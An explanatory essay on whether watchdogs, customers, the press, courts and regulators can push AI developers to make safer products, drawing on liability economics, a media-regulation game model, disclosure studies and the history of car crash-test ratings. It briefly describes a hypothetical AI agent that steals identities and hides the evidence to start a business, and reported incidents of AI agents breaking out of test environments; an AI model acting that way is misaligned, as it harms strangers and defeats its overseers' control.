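# Can watchdogs, parents, customers and governments push AI developers to make safe products?

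## Why buyers alone may not make AI safe, and what outside pressure could add

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sell the public AI chatbots that answer questions or keep people company, image generators, and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A chatbot can give a sick person bad advice, an image generator can produce a fake nude photograph of a real woman, and an agent can break into a computer. How often these harms occur depends partly on choices the companies make, such as how long they test a product, which safeguards they build and what they decline to release.

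Outside pressure is any penalty or reward that a company faces from people who do not run it. Watchdog groups, parents, customers, journalists, regulators and courts can all apply it. The need for it depends on how safe a company would make its products anyway, just to sell them.

### The ordinary case for market discipline

Economists have a standard argument that the market would provide a good deal of safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set it out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The argument assumes that a company knows how dangerous its product is, and that buyers know too, either before they buy or from seeing what happens to earlier buyers. People who prefer safety will then refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it. A company that sells it anyway loses its reputation and may bring on lawsuits and burdensome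 rules. So a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should find safety worth paying for, even if it cares only about profit.

Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but use it as a worst case, because the other motives of founders and employees will mostly push towards safety.

The argument that buyers will make AI safe looks sound for some risks. A blog essay, *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), sorts risks by whether a free market normally shrinks or magnifies them, and notes that safety and profit sometimes align. A firm that pays for a coding assistant will notice if the assistant deletes the firm's files, and will stop paying.

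But buyers have to want the safer product as well as recognise it. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, writes that Ford offered seat belts in 1956 for an extra $9, in a safety campaign called Lifeguard. Anyone could see what a seat belt was for, yet the campaign gave Ford no edge over its competitors, and the company cut it back. This fits what Arbel describes as the industry's wisdom at the time, that "safety doesn't sell", though one campaign is weak evidence about buyers in general.

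### Where the argument weakens for AI

Askell and colleagues say that market forces, liability law (a company's legal duty to pay for harm its product caused) and regulation give companies incentives to make safe products. They argue that all three are weaker for AI than for most products. Much of their argument concerns what buyers can know, who gets hurt and how much companies gain by moving fast.

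Airline passengers can judge ticket prices and legroom, but not the software that helps fly the plane. Askell and colleagues use this example to illustrate the problem facing buyers of AI. The *information gap* is the difference between what a company knows about its product's safety and what buyers can find out. Buyers who can't tell a carefully made chatbot from a carelessly made one have no reason to pay more for the careful one, so the company that spent money on care gets nothing back for it. Buyers could wait to see which products go wrong. That works tolerably for small, frequent failures, although some people are hurt before buyers learn which products to avoid, and it works badly for failures that nobody can undo.

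The company may not know much either. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, are hard to interpret, and nobody can test every input a user might type. An overconfident developer can therefore release something dangerous in good faith. This makes the gap harder to close than when a car maker hides a known defect, because the AI developer may have no record of the danger for an investigator to find.

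Other harms fall on people who had no part in buying the product. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake part that could lengthen stopping distances. A driver might consider that risk when choosing a car, but a pedestrian has no say in that choice. Economists call such *third-party harm* a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of courts using AI software to estimate a defendant's risk before trial. If the software is biased, the defendant suffers, not the court that bought it. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to steal strangers' identities and hide the evidence. A harmed user could switch to another product, but the strangers aren't customers and have no purchases to withdraw.

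The market also rewards speed. A small firm that has kept three years of accounts in one program will be reluctant to move them, even if a better program comes along, so the company that reached the firm first keeps the customer. This is a *first-mover advantage*, and in AI it may also include early access to scarce researchers, data and computer chips. Testing takes time, so the more valuable it is to be first, the more a developer stands to lose by testing.

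Competition can turn that cost into what Askell and colleagues, following earlier work on AI races, call a race to the bottom. Suppose two developers each plan six months of safety testing. One cuts its testing to four months to launch earlier. The other now expects to come second, so it cuts to four as well, and perhaps to three. They end up roughly level, as they began, but both sell a riskier product than either would have chosen. A price war has the same structure, but it benefits the public at the expense of the companies' own margins, while a safety race leaves other people less protected.

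Askell and colleagues hedge this part of the argument heavily. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that arriving late is more often better than arriving first. If so, speed matters less and companies are under less pressure to skimp on safety. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also ask why drug companies, which badly want to reach the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and buyers have together made it expensive for companies to sell dangerous drugs.

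One of their premises, that little regulation was aimed at AI, held in 2019 but is now out of date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that US state legislatures introduced about 700 bills on AI in 2024 and passed dozens of them. The information gap and third-party harm remain.

### What watchdogs, parents, customers and governments can do

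A watchdog is an organisation independent of the company that tests, rates or investigates its products and publishes what it finds. A parent who can't run a thousand test conversations with a chatbot can read the report of a group that did. But a watchdog cannot make anybody act on its report, and it usually sees only what any user sees. It needs the company's consent or a legal order to look at internal records, which is why some reformers want outside auditors with guaranteed access.

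Customers can leave, or they can stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses *exit* and *voice*. Both can reach a company quickly. Lost subscriptions, for example, show up in its accounts within weeks. But neither response necessarily favours safety, because a safeguard that protects one user can annoy another, who may leave or complain because the company added it.

Parents often neither use the product nor pay for it, but they can forbid their children to use it, turn on whatever controls the company provides, complain to journalists and legislators, and sue. Unlike a complaint, a lawsuit can make a company pay for harm, and it sometimes brings internal documents into the open. But lawsuits usually come after a child has been hurt, and liability is less effective when the harm is very large or its cause is hard to prove.

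Unlike buyers, governments can fine a company, require tests, demand records or take a product off the market. In the United States, a state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a state, can also sue under consumer protection law. Governments can act for people who are harmed by a product but aren't its customers, such as a pedestrian or a victim of identity theft. But the information gap limits governments too. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot assess a system may be too strict or too lax, and that companies can often relocate to escape national rules.

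Each source of pressure lacks something another has. Test results can't force a developer to make a product safer unless a buyer, court or regulator acts on them, and regulators have to guess which products are unsafe if they don't have those results.

### What counts as discipline

People who say that pressure "worked" can mean different things. Here, *discipline* means three separate results: the company changes the product, the change works as promised, and harm falls.

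Ford's seat belts show why it helps to separate whether a product changed from whether the change reduced harm. Ford did offer belts that could hold a driver in his seat in a crash, but a belt prevents no injuries if buyers decline it or leave it unbuckled. Similarly, suppose an AI company responds to angry parents by adding an age check. The announcement shows only that the product changed. If thirteen-year-olds get through by typing a false birthday, the check doesn't work. If it does stop them, they may move to a rival app with no checks, which is called *displacement*, and total harm may stay the same or even rise.

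The third result is also the hardest to establish, because harm can fall for reasons unrelated to the pressure. Companies fix problems for their own purposes, fashions change, and better models make fewer mistakes.

### Disagreement over what is enough

The most optimistic writers on AI safety are less devoted to free markets than their reputation suggests. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in the Axios interview *Facebook's Yann LeCun* that most companies simply maximise profits and that "all sorts of rules and laws" keep the economy from getting out of control. He expected the same of AI. The forum post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* quotes his comparison of AI with cars and aeroplanes, which engineers made safe by "a process of iterative refinement", with some people hurt along the way. He was still optimistic in 2026. When Forlini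 (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked about recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, he blamed badly designed environments and poor human oversight, and called the incidents "totally preventable".

They may well have been preventable, but the people in charge did not prevent them. LeCun's engineering answer leaves open what incentives would make those people act differently next time.

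Narayanan and Kapoor think that market forces will often give companies enough reason to avoid accidents, and that regulation should "fill any gaps". They list earlier races to the bottom in steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation, and say that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. Their best modern evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety helped cause these commercial results.

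Four companies make a small sample, and the case of the fourth, Tesla, was unsettled when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. A government also took away Cruise's licence, so the example is better evidence for markets backed by a regulator than for markets alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a counterexample, social media, where neither buyers nor regulators did much for safety. Everyone can see that a car has crashed and whose car it was, whereas researchers still dispute what a recommendation algorithm does to its users. They expect some AI products to resemble cars in this respect and others to resemble social media.

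Chisholm's *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Foundation for Economic Education, October 2026) takes a more restrictive line, arguing that legislators should try existing law before they write new rules for AI. Much of the disagreement among people who want outside pressure concerns this point. Weil would make liability the core of AI policy, because it can work while experts still disagree about how large the risks are. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, also wants companies to pay for the damage they cause, but objects to investors such as Joe Lonsdale who treat liability as a reason to do without regulation. Marcus argues that liability is pointless without suitable regulation. Both positions treat pressure as a complement to the market, but they differ over which kind of pressure to rely on most.

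*AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026), an essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, gives reasons to distrust both. It points out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place, and that some governments have suspended whole platforms in the name of fighting false information. It proposes adding independent bodies: oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. Its working model is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. The essay acknowledges that Meta pays for the Board, chose many of its first members and can ignore its broader recommendations. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual cases, which is a real constraint, but one that Meta agreed to. A company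 that did not want such a board would need some other reason to accept one.

The bleakest view is that competition will overwhelm all of this unless the law binds every developer at once. Anthropic's chief scientist defended the dropped pledge by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to back an international means of slowing AI development, arguing that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company originally aimed to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", but concludes that the whole field must now slow down. He had already called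 for mandatory testing in June, and Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would say strict rules would lock in Anthropic's dominance.

That suspicion is reasonable, but the argument does not depend on Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei but agrees about the race, and thinks a handful of unencumbered companies fighting for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Karpf doubts, however, that friendly monitors can stop it. Amodei had compared monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, with the supervision of banks. In a newsletter on the same essay, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them. Hadfield, who co-wrote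 the 2019 paper, has also moved towards legal measures. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes official registers of the most capable models and of autonomous agents.

The argument from competition is probably stronger for some products than for others. A chatbot company that adds a parental control spends some engineering time and perhaps loses some teenage users. If it holds back its most capable model for six months, it could lose its place among the leaders. Angry customers and bad press might be enough to make the company add the control, but far from enough to make it accept the delay.

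## How outside pressure changes a company's decisions

### Paying for only some of the harm

Suppose an AI product has a 5% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution would reduce the average harm from $100 million a year to $20 million. Since that saves $80 million for $50 million, a company that always paid for the harm would take the precaution.

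Now suppose the company pays in only one case in three, because many victims never sue or can't prove what hurt them. The precaution then saves the company about $27 million a year and still costs $50 million. A company that cares only about profit will leave the danger in place, even if its engineers know these figures exactly. The precaution would be worth buying only if the company expected to pay in more than 62.5% of cases (50 divided by 80).

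Outside pressure can change every number in this calculation. An investigator who traces harm to its source raises the chance that the company pays. A regulator who adds a fine raises the amount, and so do customers who leave after a scandal. Researchers who publish free safety tests can make the precaution cheaper. If its price fell to $25 million, the company would buy it even though it pays for harm only one time in three. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, the prospect of judgments and settlements can push AI developers towards safer practices even before anyone is hurt.

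The one-in-three figure is invented, and the real figure for AI is unknown. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* gives some reasons why companies may often escape liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable even when they took reasonable care, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to show that the company was negligent, and the industry has barely settled what reasonable care is. The blame may also be split among the firm that built the model, the cloud provider, the business that customised the product and the user who gave it a task. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, adds that a court can sometimes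 infer fault without looking inside the system, as it might if a self-driving car runs a red light.

Courts could in principle make up for the cases they miss by making companies pay more in the cases they catch. A company that pays one time in three would have the right incentive if it paid $6 billion each time instead of $2 billion, but this works only if the company has $6 billion.

### Harm larger than the company

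The policy writer Dean Ball, whose move from a think tank to OpenAI was covered in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, illustrates this limit with a real company. He imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball puts Anthropic's value at $800 billion. A judgment for the full amount would bankrupt the company, but so would a much smaller one. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if avoiding them costs real money today.

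Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes Ball's argument and replies that the incentive is large but still too small, and that the shortfall can be estimated. If the $5 trillion attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society. Baker assumes that the company would go bankrupt once it owed about $400 billion, since much of its market value is goodwill that would vanish in the crisis. Preventing the attack is therefore worth only $40 million to the company, less than a tenth of its value to society.

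Baker then uses a curve on which every $20 million of spending divides the remaining risk by ten, because the first safety measures usually do the most good. On that curve, the company would choose to spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. Although the company would spend more than a third of the right amount, it would leave expected damage of about $109 million instead of $8.7 million, more than twelve times as much. (Baker gives $122 million for the larger figure, apparently by including the company's own spending.)

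A small company reaches the limit much sooner. If the company in the $2 billion example is worth only $500 million, the precaution cuts its chance of losing everything by four percentage points, which is worth $20 million a year to its owners. They won't pay $50 million for that, even if they are certain that a court would hold the company responsible.

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages *judgment-proof*. According to another Lawfare article, judgment-proof AI companies take too little care, and victims bear the losses the companies cannot pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The developer would go bankrupt before it could compensate the families.

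There are several proposals for getting round the limit. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company can pay, much as associations in US states cover the debts of failed insurers. This would give every other company a financial reason to care whether its rivals are reckless, though it would not further deter the company that caused the disaster, which would be bankrupt either way. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) instead favours punitive damages that take account of uninsurable risks. A company whose system caused a small accident would pay extra for the catastrophe that the same carelessness might have caused, while it still had the money. The commentary acknowledges the difficulty of estimating the size of a disaster that did not happen. Compulsory insurance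 is another possibility. Regulators can also avoid the problem by fining a company for skipping a test, because the fine can be far smaller than the possible harm.

### A game with developers, users and the press

Buyers can refuse dangerous products before any court acts, if they know which ones are dangerous. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, built a mathematical game to test whether news reports alone could get AI developers to make safe products. In each round, one user meets one developer, who has already chosen to make either a safe product, at an extra cost *c*, or an unsafe one. The user then adopts or refuses the product. If the user adopts it, the developer gains *b* whether or not the product is safe. The user gains *B* if it is safe and loses a larger amount, *L*, if it isn't.

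Users cannot directly observe which kind of product they face. They can adopt everything, refuse everything, or follow a news outlet's advice. Good outlets investigate and identify a developer correctly with probability *q*, but their reports cost the user *k*. Careless outlets are free but correct only half the time.

| What the user does | User's payoff if safe | User's payoff if unsafe | Developer's payoff if safe | Developer's payoff if unsafe |
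|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | −c | 0 |
| Adopts everything | B | −L | b − c | b |
| Follows careless reports | 0.5B | −0.5L | 0.5b − c | 0.5b |
| Follows good reports | qB − k | −(1−q)L − k | qb − c | (1−q)b |

The players start with a mixture of strategies, and those that earn more than the average become more common, as if players were copying others who did better instead of calculating their best choice. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues followed the mixture over time, using equations for very large populations and simulations of 100 users and 50 developers.

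In a model with no government, good reporting could sustain safe products and widespread adoption, but only under certain conditions. In the main setting, reports were right 90% of the time and adoption was worth 0.4 to the developer. Cooperation broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25, or when reports cost users more than about 0.35. As either cost rose, the reports had to be more accurate.

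Correia da Fonseca and colleagues do not give the following threshold, but it follows from their payoffs. Suppose a share *g* of users follow good reports and the rest adopt everything. A safe developer wins a fraction *q* of the followers and all of the others, so it earns gqb + (1−g)b − c. An unsafe developer fools a fraction 1−q of the followers and also wins all of the others, so it earns g(1−q)b + (1−g)b. Subtracting one from the other shows that safety pays only when

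g(2q − 1)b > c.

If safety costs a fifth of what adoption brings in (c = 0.2b) and reports are right 80% of the time, safety pays only if more than a third of users follow the reports. If reports are right only 60% of the time, safety does not pay even when every user follows them. Followers then reject an unsafe developer 60% of the time and a safe one 40% of the time, and the 20-point difference only matches the cost of safety. Halving the errors in reports can therefore do as much as persuading many more users to follow them.

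In this game, only users who distinguish careful developers from careless ones give developers a reason to improve. Users who adopt everything have dropped out of the formula because they reward both kinds of developer equally. Adding users who refuse all AI products would not change the formula either, because they withhold the same business from both.

Those users tend to disappear once they have succeeded in making most products safe. A good report is worth paying for because it may warn the user about an unsafe product. When nearly every product is safe, such warnings are seldom needed, and a mistaken report sometimes leads the user to reject a safe product. In one of the paper's settings, with B = 0.4, L = 0.8, q = 0.9 and k = 0.05, following reports beats adopting everything only while fewer than about 88% of products are safe. Above that level, users do better if they stop buying reports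 and trust every developer. Developers can then cut corners unnoticed, unsafe products spread, and the reports become worth buying again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues observed these cycles in both the equations and the simulations.

Outside pressure can also fail when too few products are safe. In the same setting, if fewer than about 30% of products are safe, users do better to refuse them all than to pay for reports and still sometimes be fooled. That leaves no one to reward a developer who improves. When half the developers were safe at the start, the population cycled, but when 45% were, it collapsed until every product was unsafe and nobody adopted any. Across about 1.2 million starting mixtures in the main setting, 38.6% ended in this collapse. In the simulations, populations that started in collapse regularly escaped it because players occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

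It is hard to say how much of this applies to real companies. The model counts only harm to the person using the product, so it leaves out victims of identity theft or fake photographs. Each user in the model hears one source, while real users hear many that contradict each other. Its bad reports err at random, while real ones may be biased for or against AI. Users who refuse one product also don't switch to a competitor. The threshold is probably the main lesson that survives these simplifications. Accuracy and readership multiply each other, so an accurate report that few customers act on achieves little, as does a widely read one that is often wrong.

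Correia da Fonseca and colleagues open with cases in which press coverage was enough to change a company's decision. In 2024 Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and Google adjusted the feature after the answer spread online. Apple apologised and let users opt in to human review of Siri recordings after *The Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to them. OpenAI removed contract terms that stopped departing employees from criticising it after an investigation by Vox. These changes were all inexpensive (in the game, *c* was small), so they were worth making even if the companies did not fear losing many customers.

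### Leaving and complaining

Users in the game can only accept or refuse a product, but real customers who dislike it can also stay and say why. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". The two responses give managers different information, and one can weaken the other.

When customers leave, managers often have to guess why. A chatbot company that loses 100,000 subscribers in a month may not know whether they disliked its safety record, its prices or a new restriction. People who complain can tell the company exactly what to fix, but managers can ignore them. Managers are less likely to do so if they think those people might leave.

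Hirschman began with the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service although lorries competed with it. He argued that competition made the service worse, because the customers who cared most about quality, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The railway could do without their money because the state covered its losses. An AI company with patient investors could be in a similar position. If the most worried parents cancel their subscriptions in the first week, the remaining customers will be the ones least likely to complain.

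If a company has ten million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, its annual subscription revenue is $2.4 billion. About 2% of them, or roughly 200,000 people, would have to leave for a full year before the lost revenue matched the $50 million cost of the precaution. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because the company would save the cost of the computing power they used. A scandal that reaches every customer could drive away that many, but organising them one by one would be hard.

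People who aren't customers find it hard to influence a company's decisions. King (2011), a sociologist who studies how protest movements affect companies, notes that corporations leave decisions to a few senior managers and offer the public few of the channels that governments do, such as voting, petitioning legislators or speaking at hearings. King therefore expects disruptive tactics to matter more against companies than against states.

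Boycotts combine exit and voice, since the people who leave also say what would bring them back. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, used newspaper reports of US corporate boycotts from 1990 to 2005 to study why some targets conceded and others did not. Boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted considerable media attention, and especially when the company's reputation and sales had already declined. King was testing the theory that a boycott threatens a company's reputation as well as its income, largely through news coverage.

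This finding fits the game in one respect, since reports account for much of the effect, but the game leaves out how well the company is already doing. A company that has just had a bad year may fear another scandal more than a healthy company does. The same campaign could then succeed against one AI developer and fail against a more popular one with an identical product.

The study has limits as evidence about safety. King counted concessions to whatever the boycotters demanded, which is only the first of the three results that make up discipline. The sample came from newspapers, so it leaves out boycotts that no newspaper covered. Journalists may also give more space to campaigns that already look likely to win, which could explain some of the link between coverage and success.

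Pressure may also change a company between campaigns. McDonnell, King and Soule's *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. It argues that companies activists target repeatedly react defensively, for example by setting up a board committee on social responsibility or publishing a report on it. The committee may begin as public relations, but it gives someone inside the company the job of listening, and the company may become more receptive to later demands.

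### How pressure reaches the budget

In a real company, an engineer who wants three more weeks of testing has to persuade a manager who wants to launch. The calculation at the start of this section leaves this out because it treats a company as one person. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products, most of them based on interviews. "Responsible AI" includes work on safety, fairness and privacy. Since 2019 companies have created more specialist jobs for this work, and more of them routinely test for bias. Yet more than 120 of the studies report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short of staff and often have to fit their checks into the product team's schedule.

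Deng and colleagues found four things that help employees win support from their managers. One is tools that make the work quicker. The other three are arguments that responsible products protect long-term profits and the company's reputation, that customers are asking for them, and that present or future law requires them. All three arguments depend on people outside the company. In two of the studies, for example, work on explaining an AI system's decisions gained support once customers' demand for it became visible. A customer's complaint can therefore matter even if that customer never leaves, because an employee can use it to persuade managers.

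Regulation can work in the same way before anyone enforces it. Deng and colleagues report that companies have written internal policies, hired specialists and set money aside because they expect new rules. But a company may do these things mainly for show. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, where laws on privacy and discrimination already applied, some companies formally required fairness testing but seldom gave anyone the skills or support to do it. Appeals to reputation can similarly turn safety work into advertising.

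These are mostly employees' accounts of what persuaded their managers, and employees may not know the real reason for a decision. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. Most of the research is also about older kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, say the field still needs studies of frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

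Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must file reports telling investors about risks that a reasonable investor would think important. Harm to outsiders belongs in these filings only if it threatens the company's own finances. If lawsuits, fines and lost customers reliably made AI companies pay for harm, one would expect the filings to mention that harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Risks Count?* with 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They could compare 1,901 of the incidents with filings made both before and after. They used language models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, and people who checked samples agreed closely with the models' sorting.

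For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, the Gemini chatbot made by Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings covered that type of risk. The same month, changes to Alphabet's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but its filings mentioned no such risk.

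Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from who can hold the company accountable. A person whose privacy a company has violated can sue or complain to a regulator, but no one person owns the public's access to reliable news. Fraud supports this reading, because when criminals used AI for scams, the victims bore most of the loss, and 42% of those incidents fell under a type of risk that the company never disclosed.

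Another explanation for some of the silence is that large companies can absorb large costs. A misleading image in Google Search costs Alphabet very little, however much it harms the person pictured. Apple and Amazon rarely disclosed the relevant risks even when their AI systems failed users or injured workers. Together with Ball's argument, this suggests that the threat of having to pay for harm works poorly when the amount is too small for a rich company to notice or too large for any company to pay.

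Companies have become more open about risks. The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although the share for harms to society hardly changed. But only 1% of incidents led a company to revise what it told investors in a way that referred to the incident's technology, product or harm. Allmendinger and colleagues found that when companies did change their products, they did so under pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

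Disclosure may still do some good. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But a vague warning that AI "may produce errors" gives an investor much less to act on than a record of mine injuries, which are easy to count and clearly the operator's concern.

The study measured what companies disclosed, not what they paid, so an undisclosed harm may still have been costly. It also left out companies that do not file with the Commission, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

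## Cars: crash-test ratings and the Volkswagen emissions fraud

In 1965 about 49,000 people died on American roads. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), carmakers had long blamed drivers and road conditions, and the states, which then made the rules on vehicle safety, accepted that explanation. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), an official history, adds that the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches after Ford's Lifeguard cars failed to sell. Buyers who wanted a safer car had very little information to help them choose one.

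### Nader and the 1966 law

In November 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the car industry. Its best-known target was the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that Nader said was prone to skid at the rear and roll over. He argued more broadly that drivers will always make mistakes, so companies should build cars that protect people in a crash. He made the same case to a Senate subcommittee in February 1966.

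General Motors had already hired private detectives to investigate Nader. They questioned his friends and relatives about his private life and followed him into a Senate office building. The lawyer who arranged the investigation told the lead detective that the company wanted to "get something, somewhere, on this guy". After the press found out, the company's president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing, and Nader's book became a bestseller. Nader sued, and General Motors settled in 1970 for $425,000. He promised to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring the company.

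Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in the summer of 1966, with no recorded votes against it in either chamber. The act let the federal government set safety standards, inspect factories, fine companies and ban the sale of cars that fell short. It also required manufacturers to tell owners about defects. The new standards brought in shoulder belts, collapsible steering columns and dual braking systems.

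The scandal probably did more to strengthen the law than to get it passed. President Johnson had sent Congress his own proposals on March 2, a week before General Motors admitted to the investigation, and both chambers then toughened them. When the subcommittee's chief counsel heard that detectives had followed Nader into the building, he told the chairman, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." The Corvair may not have deserved its reputation. In federal tests published in 1972, the early models handled at least as well as some rivals.

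The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credits the legal changes with saving more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. That estimate is surely too high, because deaths per mile had already fallen by more than two-thirds between 1925 and 1965, and some of the later improvement would probably have happened anyway.

### Ratings that buyers could use

Buyers can't tell from a legal minimum which of two legal cars is safer. In 1979 the federal government began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour, 5 more than its standard required, and publishing the results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the programme, added five-star ratings in 1993, according to its page *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades*. Manufacturers redesigned their cars' front structures and restraints. Researchers still dispute how much this helped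 in ordinary crashes, which are mostly less violent than the test.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began its own ratings in 1995. William Haddon, the first head of the federal safety programme, had left the government in 1969 to run the institute. Insurers fund it, so it does not need carmakers' money for its tests. They gain when cars protect people better, because they pay for injuries and repairs.

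The institute's original frontal test, called the moderate-overlap test, drove 40% of a car's width into a barrier. By 2012 nearly all new cars earned the top rating, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. Adrian Lund, then the institute's president, said in Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings* that part of the problem was that most manufacturers designed their cars to "ace" this test and the government's full-width one, but had not dealt with crashes in which only the front corner hits something.

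### The small-overlap test

The institute introduced a test of that crash in August 2012. A car travels at 40 miles per hour into a rigid barrier five feet tall, hitting it with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. This resembles hitting a tree or a pole, or clipping an oncoming car. The barrier misses the main structure meant to crumple and absorb the impact, so the force goes into the front wheel and the compartment around the driver's legs.

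IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2012) allows the speed to vary by only 0.6 miles per hour and the overlap between car and barrier by one percentage point, so a car tested in 2012 can be compared with one tested in 2016. Engineers measure how far the structure pushes into the cabin, what forces act on a dummy the size of an average man, and how well the belt and airbags control its movement. They combine these measurements into a single rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

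The first results embarrassed several expensive brands. Claims Journal (2012) lists the 11 luxury and near-luxury cars:

| Rating | Cars |
|---|---|
| Good | Acura TL, Volvo S60 |
| Acceptable | Infiniti G |
| Marginal | Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC |
| Poor | Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Lexus IS 250/350, Audi A4, Lexus ES 350 |

A buyer could not have guessed these results from the price or even the badge, since one Acura was good and another marginal.

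Some manufacturers reacted within months. By December, when the institute rated 18 family cars, manufacturers had changed the airbags, structure or other parts of six models during the model year, according to *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012). *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Brethwaite, Zuby and Nolan, 2014) reports that thirteen manufacturers had redesigned models by late 2014. Some strengthened the occupant compartment, while others made the fenders absorb energy or added structures that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, away from it.

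IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating when the programme began and 40% earned a poor one. By 2023 almost every vehicle tested was rated good. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) reported that the share of vehicles rated good had been rising by about six percentage points a year, compared with two for the 1995 test. Matt Moore of the affiliated Highway Loss Data Institute attributed the faster pace to manufacturers' use of ratings in marketing.

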